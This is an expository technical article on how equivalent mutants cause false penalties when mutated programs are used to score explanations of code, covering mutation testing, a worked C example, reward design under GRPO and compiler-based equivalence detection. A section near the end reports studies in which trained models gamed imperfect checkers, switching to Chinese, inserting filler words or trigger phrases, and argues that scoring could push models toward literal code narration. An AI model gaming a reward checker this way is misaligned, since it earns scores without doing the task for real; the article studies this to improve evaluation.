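# Equivalent and near-equivalent mutants as a source of false penalties when scoring code explanations

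## How mutated programs are used to score an explanation of code

A code explanation is a text, written by a person or a language model, that describes what a program does. Such texts are hard to check automatically because many wordings can be right, and a fluent explanation may describe the program its writer expected rather than the actual one. One approach, borrowed from software testing, is to make small changes to the program and check whether the explanation still fits the changed versions. A faithful explanation should fit the original but not a version that behaves differently.

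Some small changes, however, do not alter the program's behaviour. A correct explanation still fits the changed program, and a scoring method that counts this as an error imposes a false penalty. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this penalty for code explanations, so the evidence has to come from related work on ordinary software testing, experiments on code summaries, and research on formal specifications.

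### Mutation testing

Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing as a student in 1971 to assess how good a set of tests is. A tool makes many copies of a program and changes each copy in one small way, following a fixed rule such as "replace + with -" or "delete one statement". The rule is called a mutation operator, and each changed copy is called a mutant. The tool runs the tests on every mutant. A test kills a mutant when the original program passes the test and the mutant fails it. A mutant that no available test has killed is called a survivor. It points to a possible gap in the tests, because a programmer could make the same mistake in real code and no test would fail. *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have more recently also had language models write mutants directly.

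The usual summary figure is the mutation score, which is the number of mutants killed divided by the number that some test could kill. Kushigian, Rawat and Just (2019), in *Medusa*, define an equivalent mutant as one that no test can kill, and point out that computing the true score requires finding all of these first. In practice, testers divide by the number of mutants not yet shown to be equivalent, so undetected equivalent mutants stay in the denominator and make a good set of tests look worse than it is.

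Scoring an explanation works the same way, with the text in place of the tests. An explanation rejects a mutant if a judge decides that the text does not describe it, and accepts it otherwise. The rejection score is the share of counted mutants that the explanation rejects. Unlike a test, which a computer can run, an explanation needs a human or machine judge, and the judge can be wrong.

### A function, four mutants and three explanations

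The C function below is short enough to check by eye.

```c
int f(const unsigned char *s, int n) {
    int i = 0;
    while (i != n) {
        if (s[i] != ' ') break;
        i++;
    }
    return i;
}
```

Here `s` points to an array of characters, and `n` is the maximum number to examine. The variable `i` starts at zero and goes up by one for each space until the function reaches a non-space character or `i` equals `n`. Given two spaces followed by "ab", with `n` equal to 4, the function returns 2. Four mutants of this function behave in usefully different ways.

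| Mutant | Change | How it differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | `return i++;` replaces `return i;` | Not at all: the caller receives the same number |
| M2 | `i < n` replaces `i != n` | Only when `n` is negative |
| M3 | `if (!isspace(s[i])) break;` replaces the test for a space | It also counts tabs, line breaks and other whitespace |
| M4 | `int i = 1;` replaces `int i = 0;` | It skips the first character, so it goes wrong when that character is not a space or when `n` is 0 |

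M1 looks like a bug and is not one. Under the C rule in *Postfix increment and decrement operators*, `i++` yields the old value of `i` and adds one afterwards, by which time the function has no further use for `i`. (A pedant could object that the addition overflows if `i` already holds the largest possible integer. On most machines that would take an array of some two billion spaces.)

M2 and the original can differ only when `n` is negative. The original counts upwards and never reaches a negative number, so it continues until it finds a character other than a space, while M2 stops immediately and returns 0.

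M3 is a bigger edit than the usual operators make, and a language model might write something like it. According to cppreference, the standard function *isspace* accepts six characters: space, form feed, line feed, carriage return, horizontal tab and vertical tab. Some locales add others. Given a tab followed by "a", the original returns 0 and M3 returns 1.

Now take three explanations of the original:

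- The correct one: "It counts the spaces at the start of the first n characters."
- A plausible wrong one: "It counts the leading whitespace in the first n characters."
- A literal restatement: "It sets i to 0. While i is not equal to n, it leaves the loop if character i is not a space, and otherwise adds one to i. It returns i."

The wrong explanation happens to describe M3 accurately. The literal explanation is true of the original program, but it only restates the code in English. A strict reader could say that it no longer matches M1, because M1's return line is written differently, even though it has the same effect.

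### Judging a fixed explanation against each mutant

To score the correct explanation, a judge first reads it alongside the original program and confirms that it fits. Without this step, an explanation of an unrelated program would get full marks, because the judge would reject every mutant. The judge then reads the explanation alongside each mutant in turn, with no hint of what has changed, and answers whether it describes the code. The rejection score is the number of "no" answers divided by the number of mutants. The judge should reject M3 and M4. The explanation also fits M1, so a competent judge accepts M1, and this is recorded as a failure even though neither the explanation nor the judge is wrong.

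Li and Shin (2024) built an early version of this arrangement in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, but they assumed the descriptions were correct and scored the model that judged the code against them. They used HumanEval-X, a collection of programming tasks with descriptions and correct solutions in six languages. They first asked the model whether each solution matched its description, and dropped the tasks where it said no. They then mutated the remaining solutions and asked the same question about every mutant. The prompt asked for a 1 if the code matched the description completely, "functionally and syntactically", and for a 2 otherwise. The score was the percentage of mutants for which the model answered 2.

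Four mutation operators produced the mutants by replacing arithmetic operators, replacing relational operators (such as "less than"), changing literal values, or deleting a statement. Li and Shin drew 100 mutants at random for each pairing of mutation operator and language, 2,400 in all, from a pool of 38,018. GPT-3.5 scored between 20.7 and 51.3 depending on the mutation operator, and GPT-4 between 81.5 and 90.3. Both models are now several generations old, so these scores matter less than the study's design.

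The effect of adding a single worked example to the prompt does carry over. It raised GPT-3.5's average from 33 to 85 on the same kind of material, so a change in the judge alone can evidently move a rejection score by half its range. Part of that gain may come from a bias toward reporting mismatches. The worked example showed a mismatch, which was also the expected answer for every mutant in the test, so this bias alone would have earned the model marks, except on the tasks it lost at the first step. The same bias would lead a judge to reject equivalent mutants, and the score would count those rejections as successes.

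A description remains correct for an equivalent mutant, so Li and Shin advised avoiding such mutants by choosing operators carefully and using existing research on detecting them. However, they chose their own four operators for their wide use in the literature and availability in all six languages, and they report no check for equivalence among the 2,400 mutants. GPT-4 was marked wrong on 357 of them. It scored lowest on mutated relational operators, which Li and Shin took as a weakness in relational logic. If these mutations included changes such as "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", some of the mutants may well have been equivalent, and part of the apparent weakness would be correct answers marked wrong. The published scores are not enough to determine how large that part is.

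Research on formal specifications uses a stricter version of this design, because a computer can do the judging. A postcondition is a logical statement that must hold whenever a function returns. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) has language models write postconditions from English descriptions and scores them by the fraction of buggy mutants the postconditions catch. The choice of mutants affects such scores a good deal. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) mixes rule-based mutants with mutants from language models, and Claude-4.5's completeness score was 0.21 on the full set and 0.29 without the mutants from language models.

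*SpecRL* (2026) uses a score of this kind as a training reward, but alters outputs instead of programs. A language model proposes wrong outputs for real inputs, and the score is the share of these that the specification rules out. Because the functions are deterministic, every altered output is certain to be wrong, so the method avoids the problem of equivalent mutants, where a mutated program still behaves like the original.

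### Comparing two explanations

In the other design, a model explains the original program and, in a separate session, the mutant. Someone then compares the two explanations instead of judging whether one fits the code. The model passes if the comparison reveals what changed.

*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 62 programs, with people making 624 comparisons in all. The researchers asked each model to explain the code "in plain English", using a fresh session for every program and settings chosen to keep the output stable. They had considered automatic measures of word overlap, but these work poorly when the same logic is phrased in two different ways. They had also considered regenerating code from the summary and testing it, but feared that errors in the regeneration would hide a change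 as small as one comparison sign.

The first experiment used 12 Python programs, ranging from single functions to multithreaded systems, that GPT-4 had written with some manual editing. Each program had 27 mutants, 324 in total, spread over three kinds of change (to statements, values and decisions) and three locations. GPT-4's summaries revealed the change in 76.5% of cases for single functions but only 17.3% for multithreaded programs. Neither the kind of change nor its location had a statistically significant effect. Two of the researchers independently classified all 324 cases and agreed on 96.6%, so careless comparison of texts is unlikely to be the main source of any errors in the labels.

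The second experiment used 50 human-written programs from the Less Basic Python Problems dataset, with three mutants each. GPT-4 passed on 74 of the 150 mutants (49.3%), and GPT-5.2 passed on 85.3%. A single researcher did the classification this time. The programs were mostly short and had a single function, and it is still unknown how well GPT-5.2 would do on the multithreaded ones.

Many of the failures are clear errors by the model. In one program, a function returned the first element of a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest element at the front. The mutant returned the last element, but GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest. Other failures are less clearly the model's fault, because a case also counts as a failure when both summaries are accurate but too general to show the change.

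An equivalent mutant would be counted as a failure in the same way. If a model explains the behaviour of both the C function and M1 well, the two explanations will agree, and the person comparing them will not find the change. Under Khatib and colleagues' rule, a model that gives identical summaries of two different pieces of code has not summarized accurately. The model could pass on M1 only by narrating the return line or mentioning the pointless increment, and neither tells a reader anything about what the function does.

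Khatib and colleagues call equivalent mutants "unsuitable" for their method and suggest that anyone who generates mutants with a tool should keep only those that alter behaviour. They made their own changes by hand, intending each to alter behaviour, but do not report running the mutants to confirm it. Someone who tries to change what a program does will usually succeed, so equivalent mutants are probably rare among their 474. Still, judging by eye whether a change alters behaviour is not fully reliable, as one of their published examples shows.

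The example is a merge sort, an algorithm that divides a list in two, sorts each part and merges the results. The mutant divides the list at a third of its length instead of half. GPT-4 called this division a mistake and passed. But a merge sort that divides unevenly still sorts correctly. If the rest of the code follows the usual pattern, this mutant fails because of rounding. A third of two rounds down to zero, so a two-element list splits into an empty list and itself, and the function keeps calling itself until Python stops it. If the code had rounded up, the mutant would have sorted every list correctly, and GPT-4 would still have passed with the same remark. Running the mutant on a two-element list is enough to tell whether it is broken.

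Changes to statements can also produce equivalent mutants. Khatib and colleagues removed, duplicated or rearranged statements, but duplicating a line that sets a variable to zero, or swapping two lines that do not depend on each other, does not change what the program does. GPT-5.2 failed on 22 mutants, 12 of which were statement changes. Nothing published shows that any of the 12 is equivalent. With only 22 failures, however, even three or four equivalent mutants would give a misleading account of where the model goes wrong, whereas they would have had little effect among GPT-4's 76 failures.

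### What makes a mutant equivalent

A change in the code becomes visible only if three things happen in the same run. The program must reach the changed code (reachability). The change must alter the program's state, meaning the values it holds or the path it takes (infection). The altered state must reach an output (propagation). An equivalent mutant is one for which no input satisfies all three conditions.

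Mirian-Hosseinabadi (2024), in *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing*, works out the conditions for several small programs. One checks whether a whole number is even. If the number is negative, the original first flips its sign, while the mutant sets it to zero. The input 4 never reaches the change. The input -6 reaches it and alters the state, since the mutant now holds 0 and the original holds 6, but both numbers are even, so both programs return "true". Only a negative odd number exposes the mutant. With -7, the original holds 7 and returns "false", while the mutant holds 0 and returns "true". This mutant would survive a set of tests with no negative odd number, although it is not equivalent to the original. Testers call a mutant stubborn when it behaves differently from the original but is hard to kill, and a list of survivors does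 not show which are stubborn and which are equivalent.

Equivalence can arise at any of the three stages. Code behind a condition that never holds is unreachable, so changing it does nothing. Another of Mirian-Hosseinabadi's programs finds the smaller of two numbers, A and B, by copying A into a variable and then comparing B with A. The mutant compares B with the variable instead. A and the variable hold the same value at that point, so no input can make the mutant's state differ from the original's. M1 fails at the last stage. Every call that returns executes the changed line, which alters `i`, but the function ends before the new value can affect anything.

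The third condition depends on what counts as an output. Kushigian and colleagues (2024) ignored timing and counted only what a test can observe through the program's ordinary interfaces, so a mutant that returns the same value but takes ten times as long still counts as equivalent. The blog post *Equivalent, Redundant, Trivial and Stubborn Mutants* (2016) is stricter and includes running time among the properties that equivalent programs must share. The choice matters for explanations because one that claims the function examines each character once can rightly rule out a mutant that examines each character twice, while one that describes only the result should allow it.

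No algorithm can decide equivalence for every mutant, whichever definition is used. *Equivalent, Redundant, Trivial and Stubborn Mutants* attributes this to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any property of their behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The problem remains undecidable even when the mutant differs from the original by one small change. For any program Q, we can write a second program that runs Q and then returns 0, and mutate its last line to return 1. The original and the mutant return different numbers if Q finishes, but behave identically if Q runs for ever, because neither reaches its last line. An algorithm that always decided equivalence would therefore decide whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

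*Medusa*, by Kushigian and colleagues, states the same limit for mutants with a single change, but notes that it rules out little in practice. A function whose whole body is `return 17;` clearly halts, even though the halting problem is undecidable in general. In the paper's example, a loop runs only while `a` and `b` differ, and a mutant changes `a > b` to `a >= b` inside it. The two comparisons give different results only when `a` equals `b`, and the loop body does not run in that case, so the mutant is equivalent, even though no method can settle equivalence for all loops. Easy cases like this are common in real code, and equivalent mutants are a minority there anyway. The 2024 study found a median of 2.97% of mutants per project across seven Java projects.

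## How often mutants are equivalent, and what that does to the score

The median rate of 2.97% comes from mutants that Kushigian and colleagues inspected by hand. They used a tool called Major to generate about 408,000 mutants of seven open-source Java projects, inspected 1,992 of them and labelled 215 as equivalent. From these labels they estimated a rate for each project, ranging from 1.84% for Collections, a library of data structures, to 5.24% for Gson, a library that reads and writes the JSON data format. They aimed for a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points per project at 95% confidence. That is nearly as large as the median, so small differences between projects may be due to sampling error.

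The researchers sampled only mutants that survived the tests, because a killed mutant cannot be equivalent. The tests had killed most of the mutants, so 215 divided by 1,992, or 10.8%, is not the share of all mutants that are equivalent. The researchers treated survivors in code the tests execute separately from survivors in code no test reaches, and scaled each result up to the size of its group.

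In Gson, 20% of the inspected surviving mutants were equivalent, but equivalent mutants made up only an estimated 5.24% of all mutants. The tests killed 6,141 of the 8,893 mutants. Of the 1,764 survivors in code that the tests execute, 285 were inspected and 67 of those were equivalent, which scales up to about 415. Of the 988 survivors in untested code, 58 were inspected and 3 of those were equivalent, which scales up to about 51. Together, these estimates give 466 equivalent mutants.

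The labelling took more than 160 hours, an average of five minutes per mutant, and a single mutant could take over an hour. At that pace, checking 25 mutants for each of 1,000 programs would take about 2,000 hours. Labelling by hand is therefore too slow to be a step in a scoring method, though the labels can be used to calibrate one.

The changed code was unreachable in only 2% of the equivalent mutants. In 67% the change never altered the program's state, and in 31% it altered the state without affecting any output. M1, with its pointless `i++`, is of this last kind. The study also includes a mutant similar to M2. It replaces `start != strLen` with `start < strLen` in a loop, but unlike M2 it is equivalent, because `strLen` is the length of a string and can never be negative.

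*An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) reports that players of *Code Defenders*, a testing game, identified equivalence incorrectly in almost two-thirds of cases. Kushigian and colleagues, by contrast, discussed every mutant they were unsure of, about 2% of the sample. Still, they concede that they might have missed some equivalent mutants with complicated data flow if a tool had not reported them. If their labeling errors lean in one direction, the true rate is probably somewhat above 2.97%.

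### Why older estimates are higher

Some papers still give much higher figures. *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2024) says that 4% to 39% of mutants "might" be equivalent, and *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) repeats the range without the "might". *Mutation Analysis* (2022), a paper on fuzzing (testing a program with many generated inputs), gives 10% to 40%.

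Much of the gap comes from two mutation operators that Major does not use. ABS replaces an expression with its absolute value, which changes nothing if the value is never negative. AOIS, which produced M1, inserts `++` or `--` next to a variable. This often changes nothing if the program never reads the variable again. In a 2018 study by Marinos Kintis and others, a compiler-based detector flagged 5.7% of Java mutants as equivalent. AOIS had produced 3,770 of the 3,904 flagged mutants. Kushigian and colleagues estimate that without AOIS, the detector would have flagged 0.31%.

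However, leaving out every operator that tends to produce equivalent mutants also removes useful mutants. Take the condition `a < b`. Changing it to `a >= b` reverses the result for every pair of values, so any test that executes the condition sends the program down a different path. Changing it to `a != b` changes the result only when `a` is greater than `b`, which makes it a much better check of whether a test or an explanation gets the detail right. But in a loop where `a` counts up to `b` one at a time, `a` never exceeds `b`, so the mutant is equivalent. Kushigian and colleagues describe this as a basic trade-off for mutation tools, and some popular tools avoid the subtle changes altogether.

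The number of equivalent mutants also depends on how equivalence is defined and who or what writes the mutants. A strict definition that counts running time leaves fewer equivalent mutants. *LLMorpheus* (2024) describes a tool that has a language model write the mutants. Two of the tool's developers inspected 517 survivors and judged 105 (20%) equivalent. For StrykerJS, which uses fixed rules, the count was 5 of 430 (1%), with another 30 undecided, so the true share could be as high as 8%. These are shares of survivors, so they cannot be compared with the 2.97%. The difference between the two tools is still large, and it matters to anyone who wants a language model to supply changes like M3. In the *Code Defenders* data, up to 13% of human-written mutants were equivalent, though players had made some of those on purpose.

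### Equivalent mutants gather among the survivors

Tests can kill only mutants that behave differently from the original code, so every equivalent mutant survives. Suppose, as Kushigian and colleagues do, that 5% of mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80%. Out of 1,000 mutants, 200 survive, including all 50 equivalent ones, so a quarter of the survivors are equivalent. In their sample, 192 of the 1,289 inspected survivors in tested code (15%) were equivalent, and the share ranged from 8% to 24% depending on the project.

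Mutants that even a weak set of tests can kill are often crude, and can be rejected using an explanation that gets only the gist right. Keeping only the mutants that survive would remove these easy questions, but for a much larger share of the survivors, the only right answer is that the explanation still fits.

The closest we have to a measurement of this problem for explanations comes from work on formal specifications. In the programming language Dafny, the programmer writes logical statements about what the code should do, and a verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies them. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) mutated the code of 794 Dafny programs, left the specifications unchanged and ran the verifier again. The specification corresponds to the explanation, and the verifier to the judge. If a mutant still verifies, the specification fits it.

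On average, the specifications ruled out 82% of a program's mutants. To find out why the others passed, the researchers picked 24 files at random and examined all 284 mutants that still verified in methods with postconditions. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original, 77 revealed real weaknesses in the specifications, and 50 remained undecided. Counting all 284 against the specifications would have been wrong for at least 55% of them, and for 73% if the undecided mutants were also equivalent.

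The 77 are still useful. One program was supposed to return the elements that two arrays have in common. Its specification required every returned element to be in both arrays, but didn't require every shared element to be returned, so a mutant that always returned an empty list passed. An explanation can be vague in the same way, and mutants are a good way to catch this.

The comparison with explanations is weakened by the fact that Dafny specifications can include loop invariants, which are statements that must hold each time round a loop. These describe how the code works as well as what it achieves, so a mutant may fail to verify because it no longer matches an invariant, even if it returns the same results as before. Amaral and colleagues note that some changes to loops make verification fail merely because of where they occur. The 82% may therefore include some equivalent mutants that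 were counted as successes for the specification.

### What a correct explanation loses

The formulas here are a derivation from the definitions, not a published result.

Let *e* be the share of counted mutants that are equivalent. Let *q* be the share of the other mutants that the explanation rejects, and *s* the share of the equivalent mutants that it rejects. Then

rejection score = (1 − *e*)*q* + *es*

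A perfect explanation of behaviour rejects every mutant that behaves differently (*q* = 1) and accepts every equivalent one (*s* = 0), so its score is 1 − *e*. If 3% of mutants are equivalent, it scores 97%, a loss that looks harmless.

Equivalent mutants do more harm when an explanation must reject every mutant to pass. If *n* mutants are drawn independently and each has probability *e* of being equivalent, the chance that none is equivalent is (1 − *e*) to the power *n*. With 25 mutants and a rate of 3%, a perfect explanation passes only 47% of the time. The table also shows a more lenient rule that allows two misses.

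| Share equivalent | Where a share like this occurs | Best average score | Rejects all 25 | Rejects at least 23 of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84% | Collections, the lowest of the seven projects | 98% | 63% | 99% |
| 3% | About the median of the seven | 97% | 47% | 96% |
| 5.24% | Gson, the highest of the seven | 95% | 26% | 86% |
| 10% | Lower end of one older range | 90% | 7% | 54% |
| 25% | Survivors in the 5% and 80% example | 75% | 0.1% | 3% |

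In practice, equivalent mutants bunch together in some programs and are absent from the rest, because a loop that makes one mutant equivalent will often do the same to several others. This makes the overall pass rate higher than it would be if mutants were independent. If half the programs had no equivalent mutants and 6% of the mutants in the other half were equivalent, the average would still be 3%, but perfect explanations would pass 61% of the time instead of 47%. All the failures would be in the same half of the programs. And if each program's mutants stay fixed, a correct explanation that describes only behaviour can never pass on a program with even one equivalent mutant.

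False penalties also make up a larger share of recorded failures as explanations improve. If 30 of 1,000 mutants are equivalent, an explanation that misses half of the real differences wrongly accepts 485 mutants and rightly accepts 30, so about 6% of its recorded failures are false. An explanation that misses only 2% wrongly accepts about 19 and rightly accepts the same 30, so about 61% of its recorded failures are false. A scoring method could therefore work well on weak models but become misleading on strong ones, even if the method and the mutants stay the same.

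### Scoring the three explanations

The three explanations of the C function get these marks when every mutant counts.

| Explanation | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ("counts the spaces") | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | 2/4 |
| Plausible but wrong ("counts the leading whitespace") | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | 1/4 |
| Literal restatement | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 4/4 |

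The correct explanation loses half its marks by accepting M1 and M2. (Four mutants chosen to make a point are not a typical sample, of course.)

The wrong explanation gets a score only if the judge overlooks the difference between spaces and whitespace when first checking it against the original. A judge who misses the difference then will presumably miss it again with M1 and M2. A more careful judge would reject the explanation at that first check. Without the check, the more careful judge would reject M1, M2 and M4 because none of them counts tabs, and the wrong explanation would score 3/4 and beat the correct one.

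The literal restatement gets the highest score of the three texts, even though it tells the reader the least about the function's purpose. It is the only one that spells out every part of the code that the four mutants change, so each change contradicts it. Even a judge who looks only at behaviour, and so accepts M1, would give it 3/4.

The false penalty therefore favours explanations that restate syntax, rather than lowering all scores equally. In the formula, a literal explanation has *s* close to 1 and gains the amount *e* that a behavioural one loses, so its advantage grows with the share of equivalent mutants.

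### When the loss cancels out

If a judge scores several explanations of the same program on the same mutants, and all the explanations describe behaviour, each one loses the same marks on the equivalent mutants. Each score is (1 − *e*)*q*, so the explanations rank in the same order as they would by *q* alone. *Mutation Analysis* makes a similar point about comparing fuzzing tools, where equivalent mutants are less of a concern because only the relative number of kills matters.

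Equivalent mutants can change how explanations of different programs rank. An explanation that rejects 85% of the mutants of a program that has no equivalent ones scores 85%. A perfect explanation of a program where 20% of the mutants are equivalent scores 80%, so it ranks lower. A fixed pass mark has the same problem, because the more equivalent mutants a program has, the larger the share of non-equivalent mutants an explanation must reject to pass.

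Literal explanations distort the ranking even within one program, and a common training method can make this worse. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has a language model write several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. If every answer describes behaviour, the factor 1 − *e* cancels in the division and the equivalent mutants do no harm.

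Suppose four explanations all reject every real difference, and three are behavioural and one is literal. If 3% of the mutants are equivalent, the behavioural explanations each score 0.97 and the literal one scores 1.00. After normalization, the literal explanation gets about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. At a rate of 30%, the scores are 0.70 and 1.00, but the normalized values are the same. Once a model's explanations are good enough that they differ only in style, a tiny score gap therefore pushes the model toward literal explanations as strongly as a large one. Some versions of the method skip the division by the standard deviation, which keeps the effect proportional to *e*.

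### Training against a checker that rejects correct answers

GRPO is widely used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker determines which of a model's answers earn a reward. Checkers sometimes reject correct answers, and a false penalty is an error of this kind. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one audit it describes, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and these had been rejected most often because of differences in language, format or notation.

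Random errors of this kind are fairly tolerable. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, assume that a checker accepts incorrect answers at one fixed rate and rejects correct ones at another. The expected gap in reward between a correct and an incorrect answer then shrinks from 1 to *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive that a model trained with GRPO still improves, though more slowly, if *J* is above zero, and gets worse if *J* is below zero. In their experiments on Python programming tasks, with errors added at random, the change from improvement to decline came at *J* = 0, as predicted.

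If an explanation must reject all 25 mutants, a 3% rate of equivalent mutants makes 53% of perfect explanations fail. If no wrong explanation passed, *J* would be 0.47, and on this theory the model would still learn, though it might not get as far. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors also lower the final result when training is limited. In the programming experiments by Rad and colleagues, a run with *J* at 0.3 and mostly false rejections ended at 16.0, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker.

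Equivalent mutants cause systematic rather than random errors, though. They penalize the same programs every time, but not explanations written in a particular style. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on the answer's content, in which case their formulas correct only for an average.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested checker errors that do depend on content. They trained two small language models on sums with decimals and introduced controlled errors into the checker. In the most extreme case, it rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both still learned the arithmetic, after a delay. They also point out that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, the model gets no useful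 signal there and cannot improve in that domain. An all-or-nothing rule has much the same effect on a program with an equivalent mutant, unless the model finds the literal style that passes.

That model got round the checker by answering in Chinese, which did not make its sums any less correct. An explanation that avoids the penalty by narrating the code, however, has lost most of its value. If the aim is to reward useful explanations, passing that narration means accepting a bad answer, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept any answer containing a chosen word, and the results depended on the word. With "Certainly", the model added a polite opening, still did mostly sound arithmetic, and stopped improving at a mediocre level. With "python", it wrote code-like text with invented outputs, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

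Two things largely predicted what happened to such phrases: how often the model used them before training, and whether answers containing them tended to be better or worse than average. Among phrases that went with bad answers, common ones led to collapse and rare ones faded away. None of these experiments involved explaining code, and Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics. If the pattern carries over to code explanations, much depends on how often a model narrates code line by line before training, which is easy to count in a sample of its explanations.

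## Detecting equivalence with compilers and pattern rules

The simplest remedy for the false penalty is to remove equivalent mutants before scoring any explanation. A compiler can find some of them. It translates source code into machine instructions and can optimize them to run faster without changing what the program computes. A mutant and the original program can therefore compile to identical files even though their source code differs, and if they do, they behave identically.

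Baldwin and Sayward proposed using compiler optimizations to detect equivalent mutants in 1979. Offutt and Craft implemented the idea in a Fortran testing tool in 1994 and found 45% of the equivalent mutants on average, though their largest program had only 52 lines. In *Trivial Compiler Equivalence* (2015), Papadakis, Jia and colleagues used an unmodified compiler instead of writing a special tool. They called the method trivial because it needs only a compile command and a file comparison.

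### Compiling and comparing

The method has four steps:

1. Compile the original program with optimization switched on.
2. Compile each mutant with the same compiler and settings.
3. Compare each mutant's output file with the original's, byte for byte.
4. Remove the mutant if the files are identical, and keep it otherwise.

Several standard optimizations can make the files match:

- Constant folding works out fixed expressions in advance, so `60 * 60` and `3600` give the same code.
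- Copy propagation replaces a copied variable with the value it was copied from. In Mirian-Hosseinabadi's program for finding the smaller of two numbers, the mutant compares B with a copy of A instead of A itself, and copy propagation should erase that difference.
- Dead-code removal deletes code that can never run, along with any mutation inside it.
- Removal of unused assignments deletes a stored value that nothing reads later.

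An optimizing compiler that removes unused assignments can drop M1's pointless increment, so M1 should compile to the same instructions as the original. M2 should compile to different instructions because it can return a different result when `n` is negative. Removing M1 raises the correct explanation's score from 2/4 to 2/3, but the explanation still loses a mark for M2.

A match is strong evidence because the same instructions give the same results on every input. They also take the same time to run, so the mutant is equivalent even under a definition that counts running time. A compiler bug could in principle produce a false match, and Papadakis and colleagues add that a match holds only for the compiler settings used. The C language leaves some operations undefined, including signed integer overflow, and a compiler may assume that they never happen, so it can ignore the possible overflow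 in M1.

A mutant can be equivalent even if its compiled code differs from the original's, because no compiler reduces every way of writing a computation to a single form. For example, the Java mutant that replaces `start != strLen` with `start < strLen` is equivalent, but a compiler will produce different comparisons for the two versions unless it proves that `start` can never exceed `strLen`.

### How much gcc finds in C programs

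Papadakis and colleagues used six open-source C programs, including Git, the text editor Vim and the compression tool Gzip. They took the two largest source files from each and applied ten mutation operators to every function, which produced 129,161 mutants. They compiled each mutant with gcc four times, once without optimization and once each at -O, -O2 and -O3. At one or more of these settings, 9,551 mutants (7.4%) matched the original. The share ranged from 2% to 17% across source files.

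That figure does not show how many equivalent mutants gcc missed, so the researchers also tested it on 18 other programs, most of them small, in which an earlier study had identified 990 equivalent mutants by hand. gcc found 30% of these at -O2 and -O3, 29% at -O, and 10% without optimization. It found 45% of the mutants that alter the program's state without affecting its output, but only 25% of those that never alter the state.

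In *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations*, Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues (2017) also tested gcc on seven small C programs with 5,589 known equivalent mutants. It detected 41% of them overall, and between 30% and 48% in each program.

More optimization does not reliably find more equivalent mutants. On the six large programs, -O found 86% of the matches that turned up at any setting and -O3 found 84%, although compiling at -O took less than half as long. *Exploring and Assessing the Trivial Compiler Equivalence* (Nangraj and Laghari, 2022) compared the assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, for 436 mutants of five small C++ programs and found 39 matches at -O1, 26 at -O2 and 31 at -O3. A quicksort program accounts for the whole drop from -O1 to -O2, with 16 matches at -O1 and 3 at -O2. Heavier optimization probably rearranges some code so much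 that a trivial difference in the source becomes a real difference in the assembly code. Since a match at any level is enough, it makes sense to compile at several levels and remove every mutant that matches at least once.

At -O3, the check took just under three seconds per mutant, nearly all of it spent compiling. Compilation took 374,162 seconds in total, and comparing the mutants with their originals took 260. A scoring method would have to run the check only once per mutant, however many explanations it scored.

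### Duplicated mutants

Comparing the mutants' files with one another reveals duplicated mutants, which Papadakis and colleagues define as mutants that are equivalent to each other but not necessarily to the original. These were far more common than equivalent mutants. By keeping one mutant from each matching group, the researchers could discard another 27,163 mutants, or 21% of the total.

Many of them come from the operator that changes constants, which replaces a whole number *c* with 1, −1, 0, *c* + 1, *c* − 1 or −*c*. Applied literally to `int i = 0` in the C function, this list gives starting values of 1, −1, 0, 1, −1 and 0. The two mutants that start at 1 are copies of M4, the two that start at −1 are copies of each other, and the two that start at 0 are identical to the original. In the study, 57% of this operator's mutants had at least one duplicate.

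A correct explanation rejects every copy of a mutant that behaves differently from the original code, so duplicates do not cause a false penalty. They do distort the scores of imperfect explanations by counting one success or mistake several times. Suppose M3 and M4 are the only mutants. The wrong explanation "counts the leading whitespace" accepts M3 and rejects M4, so it scores 1/2. With a second copy of M4, it would score 2/3 without being any more accurate. An explanation that rejected M3 and accepted M4 would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

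Keeping one mutant from each group solves this problem for the duplicates the compiler can find. Kintis and colleagues suggest saving time by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from each file's contents.

### Why the method is weaker in Java

Kintis and colleagues also applied the method to 68,183 mutants of six Java projects. The standard Java compiler, javac, produced only 124 matches with the original. It found none of the 196 equivalent mutants that people had identified by hand in a separate set of six programs.

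This is because javac translates a program into bytecode, an intermediate form, and leaves most optimization to the Java virtual machine, which does it while the program runs. The researchers therefore passed the bytecode through Soot, a tool that optimizes it one method at a time. Soot produced the earlier 5.7% figure and found 105 of the 196 known equivalent mutants, or 54%. On small programs where the researchers knew the true mutation score, removing the matches cut the error in the measured score by 1 to 10 percentage points in Java and by 0 to 4 in C.

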